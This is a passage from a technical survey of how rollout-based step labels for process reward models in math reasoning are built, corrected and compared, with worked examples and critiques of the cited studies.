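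Their training experiments support this, though the differences are small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different quarters of VisualPRM400K, which has 565,000 solutions with 16 rollouts per step, and tested it against human step labels. A random quarter gave an F1 over individual steps of 63.4. The quarter with the lowest average success rates, which contains many more steps labelled wrong, gave 64.2. A quarter chosen for solutions with both correct and wrong steps had a similar share of wrong steps but higher success rates, and gave 64.7. Li and colleagues combined both properties into one score by multiplying the mixture of labels in a solution by the average success rate of its positive steps. The best-scoring tenth of the data gave 65.5, against 65.1 for the full set. A second model needed a quarter of the data to match its full-data result.

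"Unreliable" here means a low q. Either the step is wrong and the completing model occasionally repairs it, or the step is correct but hard to finish from. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and their PRMs got worse when they only raised the number of successes required for a yes. No calculation from K and N can separate the two causes, since both produce the same distribution of counts.

### Finding the first error by binary search

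At N = 8, labelling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. Finding only the first error can take fewer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, look for it by repeatedly halving the solution, a method they call OmegaPRM.

Suppose a ten-step solution has a wrong final answer and its first error is in step 7. The search goes as follows:

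1. Run 8 rollouts from after step 5. At least one succeeds, so the error comes later.
2. Run 8 from after step 8. All fail, so the error is in steps 6 to 8.
3. Run 8 from after step 7. All fail, so the error is in step 6 or 7.
4. Run 8 from after step 6. At least one succeeds, so the error is in step 7.

That makes 32 rollouts instead of 80. Ten steps need at most four checks, and the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

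Binary search saves less when the comparison is fair, with a search that checks the steps in order and also stops at the first failure. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured both methods on 800 wrong solutions from a dataset that averages about ten steps per solution. Checking in order took 5.3 checks per solution and binary search took 3.3, which is 38% fewer. Binary search used 45% fewer tokens, probably because a search in order makes more of its checks on early prefixes, where the completer has most of the solution left to write.

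Luo and colleagues state that binary search assumes the completer succeeds at least once from every correct prefix and never from a wrong one. When this assumption fails, the search discards the part of the solution that contains the error.

Repairs cause more errors in the binary search above than in a search that checks the steps in order. Suppose the completer always succeeds from correct prefixes and repairs the error 10% of the time from any prefix that contains it. The in-order search correctly identifies step 7 as the error if all eight rollouts after that step fail, which happens 43% of the time. The binary search is correct only if all eight rollouts fail after step 8 and all eight fail after step 7, which happens 19% of the time.

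With a weak completer, the comparison reverses. If the completer never repairs errors but succeeds only 10% of the time from correct prefixes, an in-order search needs at least one success from each of the six correct prefixes, which happens 3% of the time. Binary search tests only two of them, and both yield at least one success 32% of the time. So binary search suits completers that fail too often better than ones that repair too much, although it still fails 68% of the time in this example.

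Binary search also leaves most steps without a success rate, so a later user can't apply a different threshold to them. And it works only on solutions with a wrong final answer, so it can't find a faulty step in a solution that still reaches the right answer. Such solutions are common on Olympiad problems.

Luo and colleagues save more computation by reusing rollouts. A failed rollout is itself a solution containing an error, so they store it and may later search it too. They give priority to failed rollouts from prefixes with high success rates, because they think these contain mistakes the model should have avoided. With the same computing budget, their method produced 15 million training examples, 75 times the 200,000 produced by labelling every step. They aim to cut each solution into 16 pieces. Binary search alone would then save a factor of about four, so most of the gain must come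 from reuse. Many of the 15 million examples therefore share prefixes, which makes them less useful than the same number of unrelated examples. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of them.

Weighting votes by the resulting PRM's scores raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 67.2% to 69.4%, with 64 solutions per problem. A PRM trained on labels from the same model for every step gave 67.2%, the same as the unweighted vote. The comparison doesn't show that binary search finds errors more accurately, because the method also changes which solutions get labels and how many.

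To limit false labels, Luo and colleagues first ran 32 rollouts on each bare question and dropped the questions with no correct answers or no wrong ones. This filter is lenient. A question with a 5% solve rate passes 81% of the time, yet all eight rollouts from a correct prefix with q = 0.05 fail 66% of the time. A question with a 90% solve rate almost always passes, no matter how readily the completer repairs errors in it.

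### Where to spend extra rollouts

With a fixed N, every prefix gets the same number of rollouts, whether its label is obvious or doubtful. Which prefixes should get more depends on what the labels are for. If the aim is an accurate K/N, the extra rollouts should go to prefixes with q near 0.5, where the variance is largest. If the aim is to avoid labeling a correct step wrong because every rollout happened to fail, they should go to prefixes with low q.

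Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, take the first approach. They begin with 6 rollouts per prefix, group them by length and by how confident the model was in writing them, and add more to whichever group is most uncertain. They stop when the margin of error is small enough or the total reaches 32. They calculate the margin from the Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works even when no rollout succeeds. Prefixes with a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 got 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 got about 7. Their baseline used 16 for every prefix.

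The reported numbers of rollouts fit the stated margin of 0.1 at a confidence level nearer 68%. It can't be a 95% margin, because the 95% Wilson margin is still 0.18 after seven straight failures and 0.20 after 10 successes in 20 rollouts.

The early stopping is reasonable for the soft labels that Ma and colleagues train on, where mistaking 0.1 for 0 does little harm. It would work badly for "at least one success" labels, because a prefix with q = 0.1 fails seven times in a row 48% of the time, and the procedure tends to stop just when another twenty rollouts would be most useful.

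Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, do the opposite and spend most on hard problems. They set N from how often the model that wrote the solutions, a general Qwen model, got the problem right:

| Solution writer's success rate | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 128 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 64 |
| 0.9 or above | 32 |

The completer is a different model, specialised in mathematics, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues use the scheme because the completer often fails on hard problems even after a correct step. At q = 0.05, increasing N from 8 to 128 reduces the chance that all rollouts fail from 66% to 0.1%, but a ten-step solution then needs 1,280 rollouts.

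With N this large, the "at least one success" rule rarely catches a wrong step that the completer sometimes repairs. A completer that repairs a wrong step just 2% of the time will do so at least once in 128 rollouts 92% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that many steps with a success rate above zero were wrong, and they judge a step by comparing its success rate with the previous step's. On ProcessBench, a 7B version of their PRM that sampled several verdicts per step beat a 72B PRM. But their PRM also reasons in writing and runs code before judging a step, so the result is weak evidence about the choice of N.

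Sun and colleagues' EpicPRM adapts both the number of rollouts and where the search begins. In 22,000 wrong solutions, errors came early when the problem was hard and late when it was easy, so the procedure moves the first check of the binary search a quarter of the solution's length earlier for hard problems and later for easy ones. It runs 16 rollouts from the bare problem, then adds more until at least 10 have succeeded. Waiting for a fixed number of successes keeps the relative error roughly constant. With ten, the estimate is typically within about 30% of q, whether q is 0.5 or 0.15. This suits EpicPRM's labels, which compare each step's success rate with the solve rate.

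They tested the procedure on the same 800 wrong solutions, with a cap of 72 rollouts:

| Search | Prefixes checked | Rollouts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, 48 rollouts per check | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary, 48 rollouts per check | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive search used 64% fewer tokens than checking the steps in order. Moving the starting point cut the number of checks by only 3%, so nearly all the gain over ordinary binary search came from running fewer rollouts per check, about 28 instead of about 50. The saving is large partly because checking in order used so many tokens. The adaptive search still used 88 rollouts per solution, slightly more than the 80 needed to label all ten steps with eight rollouts each. A team already working at N = 8 would therefore get better estimates from this procedure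 but wouldn't save compute.

Sun and colleagues also replace K/N with a ratio that weights each rollout by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its text is under the model. They argue that this removes the chance error in counting successes, but it is hard to see how. The completer already samples rollouts in proportion to their probability, so K/N is right on average. As printed, the formula gives more weight to less likely rollouts, and it still returns zero when none succeed.

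### More information from the same rollouts

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* proves that K/N is the best unbiased estimate that N rollouts from a single prefix can give, and then draws extra information from the labels of neighbouring steps. If the completer writes the next step itself, the success probability before that step equals the average success probability after it, taken over all the steps it might write. The rollouts already run from the next prefix are therefore also evidence about the current one.

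The method takes a weighted average of the two fractions, with weight c on the current step and 1 − c on the next. If v is the variance of q across possible next steps, the formula for the error simplifies to

c² · q(1 − q)/N + (1 − c)² · [q(1 − q)/N + v(1 − 1/N)].

When the next step hardly affects the chance of success, v is near zero, and averaging the two fractions equally is as good as doubling the rollouts. When the chance of success varies a lot across next steps, the second fraction is mostly noise as an estimate of the first. At q = 0.5 and N = 8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across next steps, the best weighting makes the eight rollouts as good as about ten. In the paper's simulation, the gain is also equivalent to about 25% more rollouts. In practice v is unknown, so the method estimates it from the verifier's predictions, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

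On 500 MATH problems, a verifier built on a DeepSeek model chose the right solution out of 32 for 25.8% of problems with the method and 23.6% without it. A verifier built on a Qwen model scored 29.0% both with and without the method. The method improved beam search by 0.8 points with the DeepSeek verifier and 1.4 points with the Qwen one. A constant weight of 0.9 on the current step also reached 25.8% in the DeepSeek test, so the more elaborate weighting may not matter much.

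The averaging is unbiased only if the next step is typical of what the completer would write. When a different model wrote the solution, its next step may be systematically better or worse than the completer's, and the combined label then estimates neither model's q. Averaging also makes errors harder to locate. If the last correct step has a success rate of 0.9 and the wrong step after it has 0.1, a weight of 0.9 on the correct step's own estimate lowers its label to 0.82.

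Another way to use the rollouts better is to train the PRM on the count K itself. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* has the PRM output two numbers for each prefix: a predicted success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the prediction is confident. Together they define a Beta distribution for q with parameters α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. Averaging the binomial distribution over that range of q gives the probability of the observed count,

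P(K | N, α, β) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K rollouts out of N and B is the Beta function. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose the PRM predicts μ = 0.5 and the completer succeeds in 2 of 16 rollouts. If the prediction is very confident (a very high κ), that count has a probability of 0.2% and the loss is 6.3. With κ = 2, which makes all values of q equally likely, the probability is 5.9% and the loss is 2.8. If 8 rollouts had succeeded, the confident prediction would have had the lower loss, 1.6 against 2.8. The PRM therefore learns to be confident only where its predictions tend to match the counts. A penalty of κ times the distance between μ and K/N also discourages confidence in predictions that are far from the observed success rate.

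When N is the same for every prefix, the usual cross-entropy loss on K/N is the negative binomial log-likelihood of the count, apart from a constant and a factor of N, so it already handles sampling noise correctly. The paper's argument that ordinary training on K/N makes a PRM fit sampling noise, because it treats the fraction as exact, is therefore only partly right. The paper's new loss adds κ, which allows for prefixes that look alike to the PRM but have different success probabilities. Training on counts has a clearer advantage when N varies, as it does with adaptive budgets, because it gives 16 successes in 32 more weight than 3 in 6, while ordinary training on K/N weights them equally.

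The experiments used four models and the VisualPRM400K labels, with N = 16. When choosing among 16 solutions, the new PRMs were 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate, averaged over four benchmarks, than PRMs trained on K/N. Part of this gain may come from the selection rule, which marks down solutions with many uncertain steps. An ordinary PRM can't do this. Without the extra penalty on κ, accuracy fell by about one point for the model tested. F1 for finding wrong steps barely changed, rising by about one point at most and falling by 0.6 for one model.

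The concentration κ also helps decide when to stop sampling solutions. On the MathVerse benchmark, stopping early and resampling from uncertain prefixes cut token use by 34% and raised accuracy from 44.5% to 45.6%. The same procedure with an uncertainty measure computed from an ordinary PRM's score used more tokens and reached 44.3%, so κ carries information that the score alone lacks. That information is about how well the PRM can predict one completer's success, which may be why κ helps with choosing solutions but hardly at all with finding errors. If the completer reliably repairs a certain kind of mistake, the PRM will learn to give that mistake a high score with high confidence.

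## Keeping the success rate or cutting it to yes or no

Once K of the N rollouts from a prefix have succeeded, the labeller can store the result in two ways. A *soft label* is the fraction K/N. A *hard label* turns the count into a yes or a no:

hard label = 1 if K ≥ m, and 0 otherwise.

The usual choice is m = 1, which requires at least one success. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024) leave the required number of successes as a setting in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*.

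An invented six-step solution shows what each choice does. Steps 1 to 4 are correct, step 5 contains an error, and step 6 states the wrong answer that follows from it. Two completers write 8 rollouts from each prefix:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (wrong) | Step 6 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger completer:** successes | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
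| At least one success | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| At least half | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Weaker completer:** successes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one success | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| At least half | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

With the stronger completer, the "at least half" rule correctly puts the error at step 5, while "at least one" puts it a step late because two rollouts repaired step 5. With the weaker completer, "at least one" puts the error at the correct step, but "at least half" labels the solution wrong from step 1. Changing the completer flips one label under "at least one" (step 5) and three under "at least half" (steps 1 to 3).

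The weaker completer could also have failed all eight rollouts after step 1. If its true success probability there is 1/8, this happens 34% of the time, and both rules then put the error at step 1. With either completer, the soft labels are higher for the correct steps than for the wrong ones, but the stronger completer's label for step 5, which is wrong, is twice the weaker completer's label for step 1, which is correct.

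### What a PRM learns from each label

Let s be the PRM's score for a prefix, between 0 and 1, and y the label. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

which works with both kinds of label. For soft labels some researchers use the squared error (s − y)² instead.

If many prefixes look alike to the PRM, either loss is lowest when s equals their average label. For soft labels, that average is an estimate of q. For "at least one" labels, it is the probability that at least one of the N rollouts succeeds, 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is also the success probability of a completer that gets N attempts and keeps a correct one, which is how Setlur and colleagues made stronger completers. Hard labels therefore measure the success of a stronger completer, whose strength depends on N. With N = 8, success probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 become 0.34, 0.94 and almost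 exactly 1. A score of 0.5 corresponds to q = 0.5 after training on soft labels and to q = 0.08 after training on these hard labels.

The choice of loss also matters, because squared error is slow to correct confident mistakes. Suppose the PRM gives 0.99 to a prefix whose label is 0.125. Cross-entropy then pushes the PRM's raw output (before a sigmoid function maps it to between 0 and 1) about 50 times as hard as squared error does.

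Ma and colleagues train on soft labels with cross-entropy. They argue that this preserves uncertainty, because labels near 0.5 produce weaker corrections than labels near 0 or 1. That is true when the PRM's score is near 0.5, but the correction depends on the distance between score and label, so a label of 0.5 produces a large correction when the PRM predicts 0.95. A label of 0.5 can also be quite certain, since after 200 rollouts it is a precise estimate of the completer's success rate.

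### Hard labels pull ahead after filtering

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. In a first trial, they collected six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems and had Qwen2.5-Math models write eight completions from each step. They trained one PRM on hard labels with cross-entropy and another on soft labels with squared error. Both PRMs scored an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. In best-of-8 selection, the hard-label PRM was right 65.5% of the time and the soft-label PRM 64.4%.

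They then built a set of 3 million samples, again with 8 completions per step, and made a filtered set of the 1.5 million in which a language model judge placed the first error at the same step as the one identified from the rollouts. On the full set, hard and soft labels again did about equally well. On the filtered set, both improved, but hard labels did clearly better than soft ones on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench.

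Zhang and colleagues think noise in the unfiltered labels hid the difference, and they offer two reasons for the difference itself. One is that a step is either correct or not, so giving many correct steps a label below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to tell them from wrong ones. The other is that eight completions give only a crude estimate of the success rate.

The first reason fits well, and the filter makes it fit better. The filter keeps a solution only if the judge agrees with the hard labels about the first error, so every remaining hard label matches the judge's verdict. No rollout succeeded at the first error, so the soft label there is 0 too. Zhang and colleagues dropped all later steps in their first trial. If they also did so here, the hard and soft labels differ only on correct steps, where the hard label is 1 and the soft label is lower by the completer's failure rate. That failure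 rate is noise for a test of correctness. The experiment after filtering is therefore closer to a comparison of correctness labels with success rates than to a comparison of two ways to store a count.

The crude estimates are a less convincing reason for the gap. Sampling error in soft labels largely averages out over millions of examples. The filter also leaves the number of rollouts at eight, so sampling error alone can't explain why the gap appeared only after filtering. Hard labels are also less noisy only where the completer usually succeeds. At q = 0.1, a soft label typically differs from its average by 0.11, and an "at least one" label by 0.50.

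Squared error may also have hurt the soft labels, if Zhang and colleagues kept it for this experiment. Their standard best-of-8 procedure may have hurt the labels too, because it multiplies the step scores, which suits probabilities of correctness but not success rates.

### Where to put the threshold

Zhang and colleagues also trained PRMs on the 3 million unfiltered samples with hard labels at thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. The higher the threshold, the worse the PRM did on both tests. They recommend counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds.

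High thresholds reject many correct steps. With a threshold of 7/8, a correct step from which the completer reaches the right answer 80% of the time is labelled "no" half the time. If the labeller then drops everything after the first "no", each mistake also removes the rest of the solution from the training data.

Whether the recommendation carries over to other completers is doubtful. The next table returns to the three invented completers with success probability *a* after a correct step and *r* after a wrong one. It gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often a correct step and a wrong step get a yes:

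| Completer | *a* | *r* | At least 1 of 8 | At least 4 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.06 | 0.01 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.15 | 27 | 97 | 17 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The best threshold differs between completers. The strong completer repairs most errors, so practically every step gets a yes under the "at least one" rule, and only the strictest rule separates correct steps from wrong ones.

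Zhang and colleagues found that a threshold of one half did worse than 1/8, even though their completers were good at mathematics. Their result probably differs from the middling row because they applied one threshold to problems of very different difficulty. On a problem where *a* is only 0.2, "at least half" rejects 94% of correct steps, while "at least one" rejects 17%. A low threshold is safer for a mixed set if the completer rarely repairs errors.

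Their completers probably were of this kind. Xie and colleagues compared seven completers and found that the mathematical Qwen models produced far fewer false positives than the general ones under the "at least one" rule. A higher threshold could well work better when the completer is a general assistant or a reasoning model. None of these studies repeats the threshold experiment with such a model, so anyone using one should first test several thresholds against human labels.

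The case for hard labels is even weaker if the aim is to predict success. With eight rollouts, a prefix with q = 0.4 is labeled yes 98% of the time, and a prefix with q = 0.95 almost always is. A PRM trained on these labels will score the two almost alike, although the second is more than twice as likely to lead to the right answer.

Neither of Zhang and colleagues' tests measures how well a PRM predicts success from an unfinished solution. They did try their final PRMs, trained on filtered hard labels, in a search where a general 7B model proposed eight next steps at a time and the search kept the one the PRM scored highest. The 72B PRM reached 66.6% over seven benchmarks, while an outcome model of the same size, choosing among eight finished solutions, reached 66.5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the answer, and they suggest that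 value models would suit search better. They didn't run the same search with soft labels, so the preference for soft labels here rests only on that argument.

### Why other studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels. In their audit of 160 steps, only the soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of rollouts grew. They suspected the hard labels were already good enough for the difference not to matter. They trained their main PRMs on hard labels for convenience, because two special tokens meaning "has potential" and "no potential" let them use ordinary language-model training.

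Luo and colleagues found that soft labels worked clearly better than the two alternatives they tested. They trained three PRMs and measured how accurately each classified steps in a small test set built from MATH problems. The PRM trained on soft labels was 70.1% accurate, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for a pairwise method.

The pairwise method uses two alternative next steps from the same prefix. If their success rates are u and v, imagine one rollout from each. The step whose rollout succeeds wins, and if both succeed or both fail, each gets half a win. The first step's probability of winning is then

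u(1 − v) + ½[uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)] = ½(1 + u − v).

With 6 successes in 8 for one step and 2 in 8 for the other, the preference is 0.75. The PRM learns to predict these preferences. Both steps continue the same prefix, so the problem's difficulty affects u and v alike and partly cancels. But the training no longer determines what any single score means, which may explain why the method did poorly on a test that classifies steps one at a time.

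The studies differ in several ways:

| Study | Completer | Filtering | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llemma-7B | None | Choosing among 256 solutions | No substantial difference |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini Pro | By solve rate | Classifying steps | Soft ahead by 6.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 million | Qwen2.5-Math | None | Best-of-8 and ProcessBench | About equal |
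| Zhang and colleagues, 1.5 million | Qwen2.5-Math | By agreement with a judge | Best-of-8 and ProcessBench | Hard clearly ahead |

The number of rollouts can't explain the disagreement, since all three teams trained on labels from eight.

The test Wang and colleagues used probably explains much of why the two kinds of label performed so similarly. Choosing among solutions depends only on how the PRM ranks them. The expected value of a hard label, 1 − (1 − q)^N, rises whenever q rises, so a perfectly trained PRM would rank prefixes the same way with either label. It would also rank whole solutions the same way, because each solution was scored by its lowest step score.

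Classifying steps also requires a cut-off. If Luo and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as correct for both PRMs, the hard-label PRM in effect accepted steps with q above 0.08, while the soft-label PRM accepted only those with q above 0.5. Their completer solved about half of the MATH problems, so it probably recovered from some wrong steps, and a cut-off of 0.08 would accept many of these. A different cut-off for the hard-label PRM might have narrowed the gap.

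Luo and colleagues' result also needs some caution because they don't explain how the test steps were labeled. If the labels came from the same model's rollouts, the test favored predictions of that model's success, which soft labels train a model to make. The size of the test set matters too, because with 200 steps a 6.8-point difference would be only about one and a half standard errors.

### Comparing a step with the one before

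In GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues use a third kind of label. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and label the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. For the first step, they divide by the solve rate. Once a step has no successes, they set the rates of all later steps to zero.

In the six-step example, suppose the solve rates are 6/8 for the stronger completer and 1/8 for the weaker one. The ratios are:

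| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger completer | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| Weaker completer | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0 |

Both completers now put the error at step 5, which didn't happen with either fixed threshold. The ratio works because it cancels out the completer's general ability on the problem. If a correct step changes nothing, the rate is about *a* before and after it, so the ratio is about 1 whether *a* is 0.9 or 0.1.

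The ratio still depends on how often the completer repairs errors. At the first error, the success rate falls from *a* to *r*, which is roughly *c* × *a*, where *c* is the probability that the completer catches and fixes the error. The ratio *r*/*a* is therefore roughly *c*. A wrong step passes the 0.8 threshold if the completer fixes more than 80% of such errors, as the strong completer above does.

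A correct step also gets a lower label if it leads the completer to a harder way of finishing the solution. Zhao and colleagues intend this, because they want a positive step to be helpful as well as correct. However, the same step may get a different label with a completer that tends to use a different method.

They trained GenPRM with several labelling rules and compared F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, using one verdict per step:

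| Rule for a yes | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 72.9 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| Rate falls by at most 0.3 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| Ratio at least 0.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Ratio at least 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio at least 1 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 72.3 |

The largest gain was on GSM8K, the easiest part, where a capable completer is most likely to repair an error at least once in 32 or more rollouts. On OlympiadBench, the ratio did slightly worse than "at least one". With eight verdicts per step, the 0.8 ratio again had the highest average, 80.5 compared with 78.5.

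A two-point lead is modest when the threshold did best on the same benchmark used to measure the gain. Zhao and colleagues also discarded every solution in which a judge disagreed with any label. If they did this for every rule, the remaining labels all matched the judge's, and the rules differed mainly in which solutions remained. The differences between rules might be larger without that filter.

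A ratio of two estimates is also noisier than either one. When *a* is 0.5 and each estimate uses 64 rollouts, the ratio for a correct step that leaves the success probability unchanged falls below 0.8 about 10% of the time. At *a* = 0.05, this happens about a third of the time even with 128 rollouts. A threshold of 1 rejects such a step nearly half the time regardless of the number of rollouts, which probably explains why it did worst. The method is risky with the usual eight rollouts, since a chance drop from 7 successes to 5 is enough to reject a step at a threshold of 0.8.

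### From step scores to one score per solution

Lightman and colleagues rank solutions in best-of-N by multiplying their PRM's correctness scores for the steps. They also tried using the lowest score. The product did slightly better, although it favours solutions with fewer steps.

Estimates of q at different steps, by contrast, all predict the same outcome, so multiplying them is like multiplying Monday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's forecasts of rain on Saturday. A six-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step gets a product of 0.53, while a three-step solution that scores 0.85 at every step gets 0.61 and ranks higher, even though it is less likely to be right. Taking the minimum instead keeps a solution's score low because of an early doubt, even after later steps have settled it.

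The last score, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for PRMs trained on rollout labels, won their main comparison for such PRMs, but the order was reversed for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their fuller results are less tidy. These are best-of-8 accuracies, averaged over seven benchmarks, for solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

| PRM | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
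|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K data | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts, filtered by a judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

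Using the last step's score works best for only one of the four PRMs trained on unfiltered rollout labels. When a 72B model wrote the solutions, the product of the step scores worked best for all four, though twice by only 0.1 points. Much of the last score's deficit in the table comes from MMLU STEM, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, perhaps because a final step that only names an option gives the PRM little to judge. Without that benchmark, the last score beats the product for three of the four. The PRM trained on filtered labels does best with the product, as expected if the filter turned its labels into judgments of correctness.

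Other studies support the general pattern. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found the last score best for its own PRM, whereas earlier work had found the minimum best. It suggests that the results differ because its PRM learned from soft labels rather than yes-or-no correctness labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked much better for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's kind of labels than for those trained on human labels, but overall it favours the product for weighted voting and the minimum for best-of-N. A team with a few hundred solved problems can test the last score, the minimum and the product on them.

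Apart from forecasting, an advantage of using the last score is that the completer can affect a finished solution's score only indirectly, through what the PRM learned from earlier steps. Once a solution has stated its final answer, the completer normally has nothing left to write, so the last step's label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whichever model served as completer. The drawback is that the PRM then works as an outcome model and will accept a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. In beam search the solutions are unfinished, so the completer's influence on the latest score is not reduced.

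## Finding and correcting labels the completer got wrong

No threshold or ratio removes every error that comes from the completer. A weak completer calls for different corrections than one that repairs too many wrong steps, so a team that wants labels that show whether each step is correct needs a hand-labelled sample to find out which errors its own labels contain.

### Auditing a sample by hand

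A workable audit uses about 200 solutions from the dataset. These should include right and wrong final answers, and problems with low, middling and high solve rates, which Ding and colleagues divide at 0.25 and 0.75. Skilled people who haven't seen the rollout labels then mark the first wrong step in each solution, or note that there is none. They can ignore later steps, because people disagree about whether a valid deduction from a wrong premise is correct.

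The annotators need a definition of an error. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues counted as errors any miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. They also gave the annotators reference solutions, because even these experts hesitated when they didn't know how to solve the problem. The annotators still found it hard to agree. For the flawed solutions kept in the benchmark, the first three annotators all chose the same step in 66.7% of solutions to GSM8K problems and 47.8% of solutions to Omni-MATH problems.

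*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, has a useful way to settle disputes between annotators. Each annotator writes down why the step is wrong, and those who disagree then read each other's reasons. An audit should count solutions still in dispute as a separate group, since dropping them would make the labels look better than they are.

Language models can reduce the human work. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two models labelled every solution, and people concentrated on those where the models disagreed. Two people also checked 200 solutions on which the models agreed, and they gave the same error position in over 95% of cases. This figure measures only how often the two people agreed with each other, although the paper treats it as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. An audit has to compare the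 human labels with the automatic ones.

The comparison is between the step people mark as the first error and the first step with no successful rollouts. If people mark step 6 and the first step with no successful rollouts is step 4, the automatic label is two steps early. If that step is 7, the label is one step late. The label also counts as early if the rollouts indicate an error in a solution that has none, and an error counts as missed if the rollouts indicate none in a flawed solution.

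Early and late labels need separate counts. Two completers may each misplace 40% of first errors, but if one is mostly early and the other mostly late, extra rollouts will help the first and harm the second under the "at least one success" rule. Solve rates help to narrow down the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Early, mostly at low solve rates | The completer fails after correct steps | More rollouts, or dropping these problems |
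| Late by a step or two, mostly at high solve rates | The completer repairs the error | Discounting repairs, or a different completer |
| Missed in solutions with a right answer | The error doesn't affect the final answer, or a later step fixes it | A judge model or human labels |
| Early at high solve rates | A token limit, faulty answer matching, or a correct step that leads to an unfamiliar method | Reading the failed rollouts |

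A wrong reference answer can also produce early labels, because rollouts that solve the problem correctly then count as failures. If people find no error in a solution whose answer is marked wrong, the reference answer may be wrong.

With 200 solutions, an error rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. For a third of the sample, the margin is about 12 points, which is small enough to show a strong pattern but too large to tell two similar completers apart.

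### Dividing by the solve rate

SCAN, the correction that Ding and colleagues propose, compares the completer's success after a step with its success on the bare problem:

1. A model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem. The share with the right answer is the solve rate, s.
2. On problems with a high solve rate, solutions with the right answer count as correct throughout, with no rollouts.
3. For solutions with a wrong answer to these problems, the model runs 8 rollouts from each step in turn, stopping at the first step where all of them fail.
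4. That step gets a label of 0. The two steps before it get the soft label min((K/N)/s, 1), and all earlier steps get 1.

The soft labels cover only two steps because a label that places the error too late is usually off by just a step or two.

The six-step solution from the discussion of thresholds, with its error in step 5, shows the effect. The stronger completer has a solve rate of 0.75 and the weaker one 0.125:

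| | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (wrong) | Step 6 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger completer: success rate | 0.875 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SCAN label | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Weaker completer: success rate | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAN label | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

For the weaker completer, 0.375/0.125 is 3 and 0.625/0.125 is 5, and the cap reduces both to 1, so its poor ability no longer lowers the labels of the correct steps. For the stronger completer, the wrong step's label is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, whereas the "at least one" rule would have labeled it correct.

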